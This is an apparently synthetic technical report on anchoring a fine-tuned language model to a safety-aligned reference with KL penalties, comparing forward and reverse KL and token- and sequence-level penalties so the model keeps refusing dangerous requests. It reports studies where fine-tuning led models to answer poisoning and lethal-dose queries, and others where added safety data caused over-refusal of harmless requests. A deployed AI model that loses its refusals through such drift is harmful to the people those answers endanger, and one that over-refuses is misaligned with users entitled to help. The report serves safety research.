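# Forward versus reverse KL, and token- versus sequence-level penalties, for keeping an aligned model's refusals

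## What it means to hold a model near an aligned reference

Before releasing a large language model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers call such a model aligned, or safety-aligned. Companies and individual users often train the released model further on their own data, for example to make it better at medicine or law. This further training can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the new data contains nothing dangerous.

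One safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the aligned model, the *reference*, and add a penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows as the output probabilities of the model being trained, the *student*, move away from those of the reference. It is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the trainer has to choose a direction, as well as whether to compare the two models token by token or on whole replies.

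### A medical assistant that begins to answer

Suppose a company takes an open chat model that refuses nearly every request for help with poisoning someone, and trains it on ordinary medical questions and answers. The model gets better at medicine, but it also starts to answer some of the poisoning requests.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. They gave 15 models 1,100 high-risk medical queries, on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal doses, and used another language model to judge the replies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, gave unsafe content in reply to 1.6% of the queries. Two medical fine-tunes of that model did so more often, UltraMedical for 61.2% of the queries and the other for 4.8%.

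These were finished models from different makers, each with its own data and settings, so the gap between 1.6% and 61.2% does not isolate the effect of medical training. Medical models also do not always do worse than general-purpose ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that the medical model had fewer violations in seven of the pairs. These seven included the UltraMedical models, which had done worse than their counterparts in Li and colleagues' test, so the result for one family of models can evidently depend on the choice of test.

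Controlled training runs give stronger evidence. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and tested it on three benchmarks of harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused 62 to 67% of the requests. With the same data and a constraint that protected the internal features behind refusal, it refused 95 to 96%, so the loss of refusals was not an inevitable result of training on that data.

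Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the exercise with general-purpose data. They fine-tuned two small open models on two instruction datasets without any safety-related questions, running each combination with five random seeds. Compliance with unsafe requests rose substantially in every combination, but the amount varied. After four passes through one dataset, for example, one model complied with 73 to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. The damage was much smaller when they trained a model on its own answers to the training questions, so they attributed it to the novelty of the training text and not the mechanics of fine-tuning.

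As early as 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that aligned models were less safe after training on harmless public datasets.

### Next-token distributions and the anchored loss

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the *prefix*, meaning the prompt and the reply so far, the model computes a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities are the *next-token distribution*. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the softmax step in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* when describing the models whose refusals they repair. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.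 With two candidate tokens, a token whose logit is higher by about 2.2 has a probability of 0.9, and equal logits give even odds.

A refusal therefore depends on the model's token probabilities at particular prefixes. After a dangerous request, an aligned model puts most of its probability on tokens that open a refusal. If training shifts the logits there, the model begins to answer the same request.

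Supervised fine-tuning works on these probabilities directly. The trainer supplies prompts with model answers, and the loss at each token of an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave it (the cross-entropy loss). Lowering the loss raises the probability of the supplied tokens. Nothing in it refers to dangerous requests. But the same parameters produce the logits for every prompt, so an update that improves a medical answer can move the distribution after a poisoning question as well. The growing difference between student and reference is *drift*, and *anchoring* adds a second term against it:

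loss = (loss on the new task) + λ × (distance between student and reference)

Setting the weight λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, while a very large λ keeps the student so close to the reference that it learns little. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses this form, cross-entropy plus a weighted KL term for safety, with λ set to 3.

In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) argue against a fixed weight on the KL term, because a weak penalty fails to preserve safety when the training data is harmful and a strong one reduces performance on the new task. They raise the KL weight when a separate risk estimate flags a batch of training examples, and lower the weight on the task loss by the same amount. The problem they address is general. A medical assistant, for example, should differ from the reference on medical questions, since the training is meant to change those answers,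 but it should differ very little on requests for poison. A single number λ cannot express that distinction, but the choice of prompts on which to measure the distance can.

### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ p(j) · log( p(j) / q(j) )

KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over all outcomes, weighted by p's probabilities. It is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and its unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural. In this report, *forward KL* means KL(reference‖student), which is weighted by the reference's probabilities, and *reverse KL* means KL(student‖reference), which is weighted by the student's.

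In a simple example, a prefix has only two possible next tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student has drifted to 0.5 and 0.5.

- Forward: 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.
- Reverse: 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats.

Whether forward or reverse KL is larger depends on where the student has moved. If it moves the other way, to 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL is about 0.14 and reverse KL about 0.07. The case where a refusal has almost vanished has to be worked out separately. For small drift the choice hardly matters. At 0.88 and 0.12, for example, both directions give about 0.002. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) states the general result that the gradients of the two directions agree to first order when student and target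 are close.

People usually illustrate the difference between forward and reverse KL by fitting one bell curve to a target with two peaks. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Minimising forward KL gives a wide curve centred at zero, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. It covers both peaks but also puts a good deal of probability between them, where the target has almost none. Minimising reverse KL gives a narrow curve that covers only one peak.

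The narrow curve has a reverse KL of about 0.69 nats, against 0.94 for the wide one. Reverse KL averages over places where the fitted curve has probability, and there the narrow curve differs from the target by only a factor of two. The narrow curve's forward KL is about 8.3 nats, against 0.46 for the wide curve, because forward KL averages over the whole target, including the peak that the narrow curve misses. This is why forward KL is called *mode-covering* and reverse KL is called *mode-seeking*.

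Zucchet and Linderman consider this picture an imperfect proxy for language models, since it involves continuous quantities and no neural network. Applying it to anchoring calls for further caution, because a single bell curve can never match a two-peaked target, while a student that starts as a copy of the reference matches it perfectly before training begins. The new task then pulls the student away from the reference, and we cannot tell from the labels where the new task and the penalty will balance.

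### Direction, unit, source of text and prompts

The direction of the KL is easily confused with other choices about the penalty, such as its unit. A *token-level* penalty compares next-token distributions at each prefix and adds up the results, treating the prefixes as given. A *sequence-level* penalty compares the probabilities that the two models assign to whole replies, and its gradient also accounts for how an early token changes what comes later.

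The penalty is *on-policy* if the student writes the replies on which the two models are compared, and *off-policy* if the replies come from the reference or a fixed dataset. This choice determines which prefixes the penalty is computed on. A student that has begun to comply with dangerous requests will write prefixes that end partway through a dangerous answer, while the reference will mostly write refusals.

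The KL penalty also depends on which prompts it is measured over. Goel and colleagues define theirs over prompts from the fine-tuning set. In the medical example, these would be ordinary medical questions, and a student could have zero KL on all of them while answering every request for poison. The penalty could protect refusals only indirectly, through the shared parameters. Adding dangerous requests to the penalty's prompts protects refusals directly, but it requires collecting those requests.

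The direction of the KL is often tied to which model writes the text. Zucchet and Linderman point out that a sequence-level reverse KL requires replies from the student, because it is an average over the student's replies, while a sequence-level forward KL requires them from the teacher, here the reference. At the token level, one can compute either direction at any prefix, regardless of who wrote it.

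| Who writes the replies | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
| The student (on-policy) | Possible only as a token-level penalty | Adds up to the sequence-level reverse KL |
| The reference (off-policy) | Adds up to the sequence-level forward KL | Possible only as a token-level penalty |
| A fixed dataset (off-policy) | Possible only as a token-level penalty, unless the dataset is a sample from the reference | Possible only as a token-level penalty |

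The token-level penalties add up to the value of the sequence-level penalty, but their gradients still differ when the replies come from the student, as the chain rule of KL divergence shows. The table helps in interpreting experiments because a comparison of on-policy reverse KL with off-policy forward KL changes both the direction of the KL and the source of the replies, so its result cannot be credited to the direction alone.

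Papers also use different names for the direction, and some do not name it. Goel and colleagues write "KL" for a term whose formula is reverse KL. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* uses the term "directional" KL. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, use "forward" and "reverse" as defined above, and describe the forward direction as support-covering. "Forward" and "reverse" only have a meaning once it is clear which distribution is the target, so it is safer to rely on the formula than on the name.

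### KL to what?

In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher whose behaviour is new to it. In anchoring, the target is the old model, which serves as the reference, and the purpose is to change as little as possible. Forward KL helps a student learn all of a teacher's new behaviour, so when the target is the reference, it helps the model keep all of its old behaviour.

Zucchet and Linderman describe ordinary supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy as forward KL with an implicit teacher, the distribution the training answers came from. An anchored loss therefore contains two divergences, a forward KL towards the new data and a KL in either direction towards the reference. This means "forward KL causes forgetting" and "forward KL prevents forgetting" can both be true, if the first claim is about the task term and the second is about the penalty.

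If the penalty is also forward KL and both terms apply at the same prefix, a student that can represent any distribution there ends up at a weighted average of the two targets. With λ = 1 this is the midpoint, so a token with probability 0.9 under the reference and 0.1 in the new data would get 0.5.

This kind of anchor came into language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF a reward model, trained on human judgements, scores the replies that the student writes, and training raises the expected score. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a student that optimises it too hard finds replies that score well and read badly. Cha and Cho credit Ziegler and colleagues (2019), Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) with the standard remedy:

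objective = average reward − β × KL(student‖reference)

Here β corresponds to λ. In practice the trainer often subtracts β × log(student's probability / reference's probability) from the reward of each reply. This penalty is a reverse KL, computed on text the student writes. Penalizing whole replies also fits the method, since Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes supervised fine-tuning as a per-token update and RLHF as tuning at the level of the response.

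In RLHF, the reference is normally the model before preference training, and the penalty limits how far the student can move from it to gain reward. To keep refusals, the trainer instead needs the model after safety training as the reference. Cha and Cho argue that the field has paid too little attention to this choice. In their experiments on Gaussian mixtures and small language models, a rare but desirable behaviour was much harder to train in when the reference had lost it, because a reverse KL penalty grows without limit on replies to which the reference gives almost no probability. For refusals, this means that the penalty can preserve only what the reference already does. If the reference answers a dangerous request, a strong penalty keeps the student answering it too.

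## What each direction charges for a lost refusal

Take one dangerous prompt and sort every possible reply to it into refusals and everything else. The reference refuses with probability p. The student, after some further training, refuses with probability q. Ignoring the wording of the replies leaves two distributions over two outcomes, and each KL divergence between them has only two terms:

- Forward: p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))
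- Reverse: q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The table applies these formulas to a reference that almost always refuses and to one that refuses one time in ten. The refusal rates here and in the later worked examples are illustrative, and the results are calculated from them rather than measured.

| Reference refuses | Student refuses | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
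| 99% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 10% | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 99% | 1% | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 6.78 | 4.59 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |

When the reference refuses 99% of the time, reverse KL gives the larger penalty over most of the range of q, the student's refusal rate. At q = 0.5, the main term in forward KL is ln(0.99/0.5), or 0.68, weighted by 0.99. The main term in reverse KL is ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.9, weighted by 0.5. This logarithm is larger because the student complies fifty times as often as the reference, so the reverse KL penalty comes mainly from the compliant replies that replaced refusals.

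Forward and reverse KL are equal when q = 1 − p, which is 1% here, and forward KL is larger below that point. As q goes to zero, reverse KL approaches −ln(1 − p), which is 4.61 nats for this reference. Forward KL grows without bound, adding about 2.3 × p nats for each further tenfold fall in q once q is small.

The reverse KL penalty is largest when the student stops refusing entirely, and this maximum depends heavily on how often the reference refused. It is 6.91 nats for a reference refusal rate of 99.9%, 0.69 for 50% and 0.11 for 10%. Reverse KL therefore protects near-certain refusals well but rare ones poorly. If the reference refused less than half the time, forward KL always penalizes a fall in the refusal rate more than reverse KL does.

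Reverse KL penalizes a model that stops refusing, because the probability lost from refusals moves to other responses. If the reference gave those responses only 1% in total, their combined term is 4.6 nats. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, therefore overstates the contrast between the two directions when it concludes that a model can collapse to a single mode without penalty. It correctly notes that the reverse KL term for an outcome is zero once the model stops producing it, but the penalty is the sum of the terms for all outcomes.

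A small reverse KL does not guarantee a small forward KL either. When a minority refusal vanishes, the reverse KL is 0.11 but the forward KL is infinite. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves that a reverse-KL objective can reduce forward KL as the amount of data grows. But the proof assumes a bound on how far the models' log-probabilities can be from their average, and its constants depend on that bound. As a refusal's probability approaches zero, any such bound becomes very large.

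### From two outcomes to the full penalty

An actual penalty compares complete distributions over tokens or replies. The data-processing inequality makes the two-outcome figures lower bounds on that penalty in both directions. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) explains that transforming the data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, and sorting replies into refusals and other replies is such a transformation. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) applies the same step to an arbitrary event to show that the full divergence is at least p · ln(1/q) − ln 2.

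The chain rule shows exactly what the sorting leaves out. The full forward KL over replies is the two-outcome figure plus

p · KL(reference's refusals ‖ student's refusals) + (1 − p) · KL(reference's other replies ‖ student's other replies).

For reverse KL, the student comes first in each divergence and the weights are q and 1 − q. Both extra terms are zero if the student has changed how often it refuses but not what it writes when it refuses or when it doesn't.

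Differences in how the two models answer when they comply can also add a lot to the penalty. Suppose the reference refuses 99% of the time and the student 50%, and the KL divergence between their compliant answers is 10 nats in either direction. Forward KL gives this divergence a weight of 0.01 and rises from 0.64 to 0.74. Reverse KL gives it a weight of 0.5 and rises from 1.61 to 6.61. Most of the reverse penalty comes from how the student answers, so the student could reduce it by answering more like the reference without refusing any more often. The ceiling of −ln(1 − p) applies only to the refuse-or-comply part of the penalty.

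Because of the lower bound, a measured divergence on a prompt limits how far the student's refusal rate can have fallen. If the reference refuses 99% of the time, a student at a forward KL of 1 nat still refuses at least 35% of the time, and one at a reverse KL of 1 nat at least 64%. If the reference refuses 10% of the time, a student at a reverse KL of 0.105 nats may never refuse, while one at the same forward KL still refuses at least 1.6% of the time.

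In this comparison, reverse KL has an advantage of 29 percentage points on the near-certain refusal, while forward KL's advantage on the minority refusal is less than two points. Forward KL's unlimited growth protects refusals less than it might seem to, because reducing a 10% refusal rate to one in a million adds only about 1.06 nats. The comparison is somewhat unfair to forward KL because it holds the size of the penalty fixed, and a trainer can choose a larger λ. But no λ makes the two directions match at every refusal rate.

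### Refusals that the reference gives only sometimes

"Rare refusals" can mean that a model refuses a particular prompt only some of the time, that only a small share of prompts call for refusal, or that a few tokens decide whether a long reply is a refusal. The direction of the KL matters most in the first case, where the reference might refuse a given prompt 10% or 99% of the time.

Such prompts are fairly common. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received replies with more than one label.

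Some of the changes are labelling noise, and others are moves between refusal and partial answer. But for some prompts, the outcome varied from one response to the next. One request for harmful instructions got three refusals, nine partial answers and eight compliant answers. If 3 in 20 is a fair estimate of the refusal probability p, the reverse KL penalty for losing those refusals is at most 0.16 nats.

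Larsen also sorted the prompts into categories by keyword. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was that unstable. On these figures, a reverse KL penalty would protect refusals about self-harm more strongly than refusals about copyright.

How much this matters depends on how much protection an occasional refusal gives. If the reference refuses a dangerous request one time in ten, a user who asks twice will probably get an answer already, so keeping the 10% gives little protection. The case for forward KL is stronger when the reference refuses 50 or 70% of the time, although at 70% the reverse KL penalty for losing the refusals can already reach 1.2 nats.

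Dropping minority behaviour can be useful when the aim is to teach a model something new. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, count mode-seeking objectives' concentration on a subset of the high-reward replies as a strength. When such an objective is used to anchor a model to its aligned version, the behaviour it drops may include the refusals.

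### Dangerous prompts as a share of all prompts

Refusals are also rare because most prompts do not call for one. Forward and reverse KL penalties are both averaged over prompts, so this rarity shrinks the penalty for a lost refusal in the same way in each case.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the student's refusal rate on it falls from 99% to 1%. Forward and reverse KL are then both 4.5 nats on that prompt, which adds 0.0045 nats to the average over all prompts. If the student differs from the reference by a harmless 0.05 nats on each of the other 999 prompts, those prompts together add about eleven times as much to the average as the lost refusal does.

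Reverse KL can add at most 0.0046 nats for this refusal. Forward KL has no upper limit, but the student's probability of refusing would have to fall to about 10⁻²² for the dangerous prompt to contribute as much as the 999 others combined. Forward KL's mode-covering behavior therefore does not solve the problem, because it applies to the possible replies to a given prompt, not to the set of prompts.

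A similar dilution can occur inside a reply if only the opening tokens decide between refusing and answering. When the trainer averages the penalty over a 200-token reply, a 4.5-nat difference at one token adds only 0.0225 nats to the average. Summing over tokens keeps the full 4.5 nats but also adds the differences at the other 199 tokens. Experiments are needed to determine which tokens matter.

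Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, measured this kind of dilution in a training set about housing law. Citations made up 81% of the loss weight, while the legal answers the model was meant to learn made up 5%. Dividing the weight more evenly between types of token helped the model learn the answers. It also changed how much fine-tuning weakened safety behaviour at the same task accuracy.

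Their experiments also show why it matters where an anchor applies. They trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and tested whether it could still pick the right citation from ten candidates for jurisdictions outside the training set. Before training, it did so 75% of the time. Training on the answers with most of the boilerplate left out of the loss lowered this to 36%, and adding a KL anchor on the boilerplate tokens brought it back to 74%. Anchoring every type of token while also applying the ordinary loss to every token gave 63%. The anchor worked best where no task loss opposed it. These results concern citations and groups of tokens, so they support the argument about dangerous prompts only by analogy.

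### Choosing and reweighting prompts

The trainer can include a larger share of dangerous prompts when computing the penalty. If they make up 5% of the prompts rather than 0.1%, losing all the refusals on them adds 0.225 nats to the average penalty instead of 0.0045. Giving each dangerous prompt 50 times the weight has nearly the same effect on the average. But reweighting a handful of prompts doesn't cover any new kinds of danger, and a student can learn to match the reference on those prompts alone.

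Experiments that mix refusals into fine-tuning data suggest that a small share goes a long way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a finding by Bianchi and colleagues from 2023 that with about 5% refusal examples in the mix, a model often replies safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. They scored the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 4:

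| Safety examples added at random | Share of the mixture | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 |

The choice of examples also mattered. With 150 examples, choosing only refusals of harmful requests, spread across types of harm, gave a score of 1.19, compared with 1.48 for a random choice. With 1,000 examples, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.53 compared with 0.57).

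These runs used written refusals as target answers and had no KL anchor. Cross-entropy is a forward KL towards the training answers, so the same calculation with prompt shares applies. However, a refusal example pushes the student towards refusing every time, while an anchor pushes it towards the reference model's refusal rate.

More safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Pham and colleagues saw this when they added too many, and *DataRx* (2026) found that mixtures that made models safer generally made them over-refuse more. In one of its datasets, raising the share of safety examples above a low level sometimes increased harmful answers again. The paper tentatively attributes this to the examples covering too few kinds of risk.

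The remedy is again to change the training prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) paired each hard attack prompt with a harmless prompt written in the style of an attack. This reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals on two sets of such harmless prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%, but raised the attack success rate on one benchmark by 3 to 5 percentage points.

An anchor can also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On these prompts, reverse KL penalizes added refusals more than forward KL does. If the reference refuses a harmless question 2% of the time and the student refuses it 30% of the time, forward KL is 0.28 nats and reverse KL is 0.58 nats.

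### The reference and the new task as two teachers

The calculation so far has taken the student's refusal rate as given, but in training that rate depends on the balance between the anchor and the new task. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student that learns from several teachers by minimising its average divergence from them. The paper suggests treating the reference as one more teacher, which it describes as a modelling simplification.

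Their theorems assume that the student can represent any distribution. Minimising forward KL to every teacher again gives a weighted average of the teachers' distributions. Reverse KL gives their normalised geometric mean, in which the probability of each reply is the product of the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of that teacher's weight, rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies sum to one.

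The proofs use two identities. The average forward KL equals a constant plus KL(weighted average ‖ student), and the average reverse KL equals a constant plus KL(student ‖ normalised geometric mean). Each average KL is therefore smallest when the student matches its combined distribution.

Statisticians have long used both rules to combine forecasts. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) calls them linear and logarithmic pooling, and cites work from 1961 on linear pooling. Di and colleagues extend this work by examining the consequences for text that a model writes token by token, and by letting the weights depend on the prompt.

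With two outcomes, the geometric rule averages the log odds, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains, which gives the more extreme forecast more influence. In the paper's example, forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5 combine to about 0.03, whereas the ordinary average is about 0.25.

Suppose the reference refuses a prompt 99% of the time, the new-task teacher refuses it 20% of the time, and the two have equal weight. Forward KL leads to a refusal rate of (0.99 + 0.2)/2, or about 0.60. For reverse KL, the geometric mean is √(0.99 × 0.2) = 0.445 for refusing and √(0.01 × 0.8) = 0.089 for complying. Normalizing these gives a refusal rate of 0.445/(0.445 + 0.089), or about 0.83.

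This does not apply to ordinary fine-tuning with a reverse KL anchor, because its task term is cross-entropy, a forward KL. The last column below shows the result of minimising the mixed loss with λ = 1.

| Reference refuses | New task refuses | Forward KL to both | Reverse KL to both | Cross-entropy on the new task, reverse KL to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
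| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

The first two rows fit the earlier pattern, in which reverse KL does better on the firm refusal and worse on the minority one. In the last row, the result for the firm refusal reverses when both terms are reverse KL, because the new task is now the more extreme teacher and pulls the refusal rate down to 0.24. The mixed loss avoids this because cross-entropy penalizes refusals missing from the new data only slightly, as long as the student gives enough probability to the answers in the data. So for supervised fine-tuning, a reverse KL anchor does better than the theorem for two reverse KLs would imply, and on minority refusals it is nearly as good as forward KL.

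Di and colleagues prove a general version of this weakness. With forward KL to all teachers, the student's probability of a correct reply is at least the expert's probability times the expert's weight. With reverse KL to all of them, even a teacher with a small weight can push the student's probability arbitrarily close to zero. This can require extreme probabilities, however. If the reference refuses 99% of the time and has a weight of 0.9, the combined refusal rate falls to 50% only when the other teacher's probability of refusing is about 10⁻¹⁸.

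If the other teachers are uninformative on a prompt and spread their probability evenly over all replies, reverse KL can keep more probability on the expert's preferred reply than forward KL does. With ten possible replies and an expert weight of 0.9, this happens when the expert gave that reply a probability above about 0.76.

The weights also matter when choosing prompts. A teacher's weight on a prompt is the fraction of that prompt's appearances, across all the teachers' training sets, that come from its own set. If a dangerous prompt appears only in the reference's set, the reference has all the weight there, and the student matches its refusal rate exactly under either direction of KL. The prompt's overall frequency makes no difference, because this idealised student can choose its reply to each prompt independently. A real student uses the same parameters for every prompt and trains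 for a limited time, so it may have to fit one prompt less well to fit another better, and the 0.0045 nats matter in that tradeoff.

### Whole replies and the continuation term

The figure of 0.83 is calculated as if refusing or answering were a single decision with nothing after it. When the student writes token by token, taking a geometric mean at each token does not give the geometric mean over whole replies. Di and colleagues show that each token's score also includes a continuation term. To get this term, take the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for each possible ending of the reply, then add these up over all endings. The term equals one if the teachers agree completely on what comes next and is smaller the more they disagree.

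How the teachers word the rest of a reply can affect the decision to refuse. In the earlier example, their refusal rates on the prompt are 0.99 and 0.2. If they finish refusals identically but write rather different answers, so that the continuation term is 1 after a refusal opening and 0.2 after an answer opening, the resulting refusal rate rises from 0.83 to 0.96. If they agree on the answers and differ on the refusals, so that the two values are swapped, it falls from 0.83 to 0.50.

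In an example by Di and colleagues, this effect grows with reply length. One teacher, an expert with a weight of 0.9, chooses the correct first token 99% of the time. After the correct token it strongly prefers one continuation, and after the wrong one it picks every later token at random. The second teacher always picks at random, so the two agree completely after the wrong token and disagree a little at every step after the correct one. Under Di and colleagues' formula, the probability of the correct first token falls from 0.98 for a one-token reply to about 0.85 for 40 tokens, and drops below half at 68 tokens. With forward KL to both teachers, it stays at 0.94 at any length.

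Refusals resemble the correct branch in that they tend to be formulaic, while answers vary. But a teacher that writes random tokens is an extreme case, and a model trained on medical answers would not do that. The example shows that a reverse KL over whole replies can favour an opening that the expert rejects, but not how often real models meet the conditions for this.

### When the new task is a reward

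In reinforcement learning, the new task supplies a reward instead of a second distribution to average with, but the same two-outcome calculation works. Suppose that complying with a dangerous prompt earns more reward than refusing, and call the difference the gap. With a reverse KL penalty of weight β, the best student's odds of refusing are the reference's odds multiplied by e^(−gap/β). With forward KL, the student's refusal rate q and the reference's rate p satisfy p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = gap/β, so q is roughly p × β/gap when the gap is large.

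| Reference refuses | Reward gap divided by β | Refusal rate with forward KL | Refusal rate with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 21% | 50% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 11% | 1% |
| 99% | 20 | 5% | 0.00002% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Reverse KL preserves a firm refusal better than forward KL while the reward gap is moderate, but at larger gaps the refusal rate falls much faster. Under forward KL, the refusal rate declines gradually, but most of the refusals are lost early.

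Neither direction can preserve refusals against an arbitrarily large reward gap. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that, when models learn to reason from automatically checked answers under any fixed KL penalty, a large enough reward gap relative to β puts almost all the probability on the single best-rewarded strategy. Their work concerns strategies for solving mathematical problems, but the theorem requires only a reward gap and a fixed β. For refusals, the gap arises when the reward favours answering and the training prompts include dangerous ones. Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so doubling β preserves the same refusal rate at twice the gap, but it also holds the student closer to the reference on every other prompt in the penalty.

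## How strongly each divergence pulls a refusal back

The refusal rates at which an anchor and a new task balance are where training would end if it ran for long enough. Until then, the penalty's effect depends on its gradient, because training moves each parameter in proportion to how much the penalty changes when that parameter changes slightly. A penalty can be large and still have almost no gradient.

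### Close to the reference

A student that starts as a copy of the reference has a penalty of zero and a gradient of zero in both directions. As it begins to drift, the two gradients stay almost equal. Zucchet and Linderman show why with a short calculation at a single prefix. Both gradients are sums over the vocabulary of the change in the student's log-probability for each token, with different weights:

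- Forward KL: minus the reference's probability.
- Reverse KL: the student's probability times log(student/reference).

When the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one, log(student/reference) is approximately 1 − reference/student. Multiplying by the student's probability gives the student's probability minus the reference's. The student's part sums to zero over the vocabulary because probabilities always sum to one, which leaves the forward KL gradient.

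This holds wherever the replies come from, as long as both penalties are computed on the same fixed prefixes. So the direction of the KL makes little difference at the start of anchoring. If an anchor is strong enough to keep the student near the reference on a dangerous prompt, it will work in either direction. The choice matters more once the student has drifted, or if the trainer adds the anchor to a model that has already lost its refusals.

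The approximation needs a ratio close to one for every token, which Zucchet and Linderman point out is a much stronger condition than a small average KL. Suppose the reference opens with a refusal 1% of the time and the student 0.01% of the time. The forward KL is then only 0.036 nats and the reverse KL 0.009 nats, which would look negligible in a training log. But the forward KL gradient on the refusal's logit is already about 21 times the reverse KL gradient, so for minority refusals the two penalties pull differently well before either KL is large.

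### The gradient on a refusal's logit

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, compare the objectives used in on-policy distillation, where a student learns to match a teacher on replies that the student writes. They examine the gradient with respect to the logits, because the step from logits to the model's parameters is the same for every divergence. At a given prefix, let r be the reference's probability for a token and s the student's. Gradient descent then pushes the token's logit up by an amount proportional to

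- Forward KL: r − s
- Reverse KL: s × [ln(r/s) + KL(student‖reference)]

On the student's own replies, both expressions are also multiplied by the probability that the student reaches that prefix. This probability is one at the start of a reply.

Under forward KL, the push is the difference between the reference's and the student's probabilities. Under reverse KL, the log-ratio grows as the refusal disappears, but it is multiplied by the student's probability s, which shrinks much faster. For example, if a prefix has one refusal opener and one alternative, and the reference gives the refusal opener 0.9 while the student gives it 0.0001, the forward push is 0.8999. The reverse push is the sum of the log-ratio (9.1) and the divergence (2.3), multiplied by 0.0001. That is about 0.0011, nearly 800 times weaker.

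The same formulas give the push at other levels of drift from this reference:

| Student's probability of refusing | Forward KL push | Reverse KL push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.0011 |

As the student's refusal rate falls, reverse KL pulls it back harder until the rate reaches about 27%, or about 16% if the reference refuses 99% of the time. Below that, the pull weakens even though the penalty keeps rising, because the penalty levels off as it nears its ceiling. Forward KL has no ceiling, and its pull stays near 0.9.

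A trainer could make up for the weak push at 0.0001 by multiplying λ by 800, but that would also make the anchor 800 times stronger at every other prefix, including those where the student is supposed to change.

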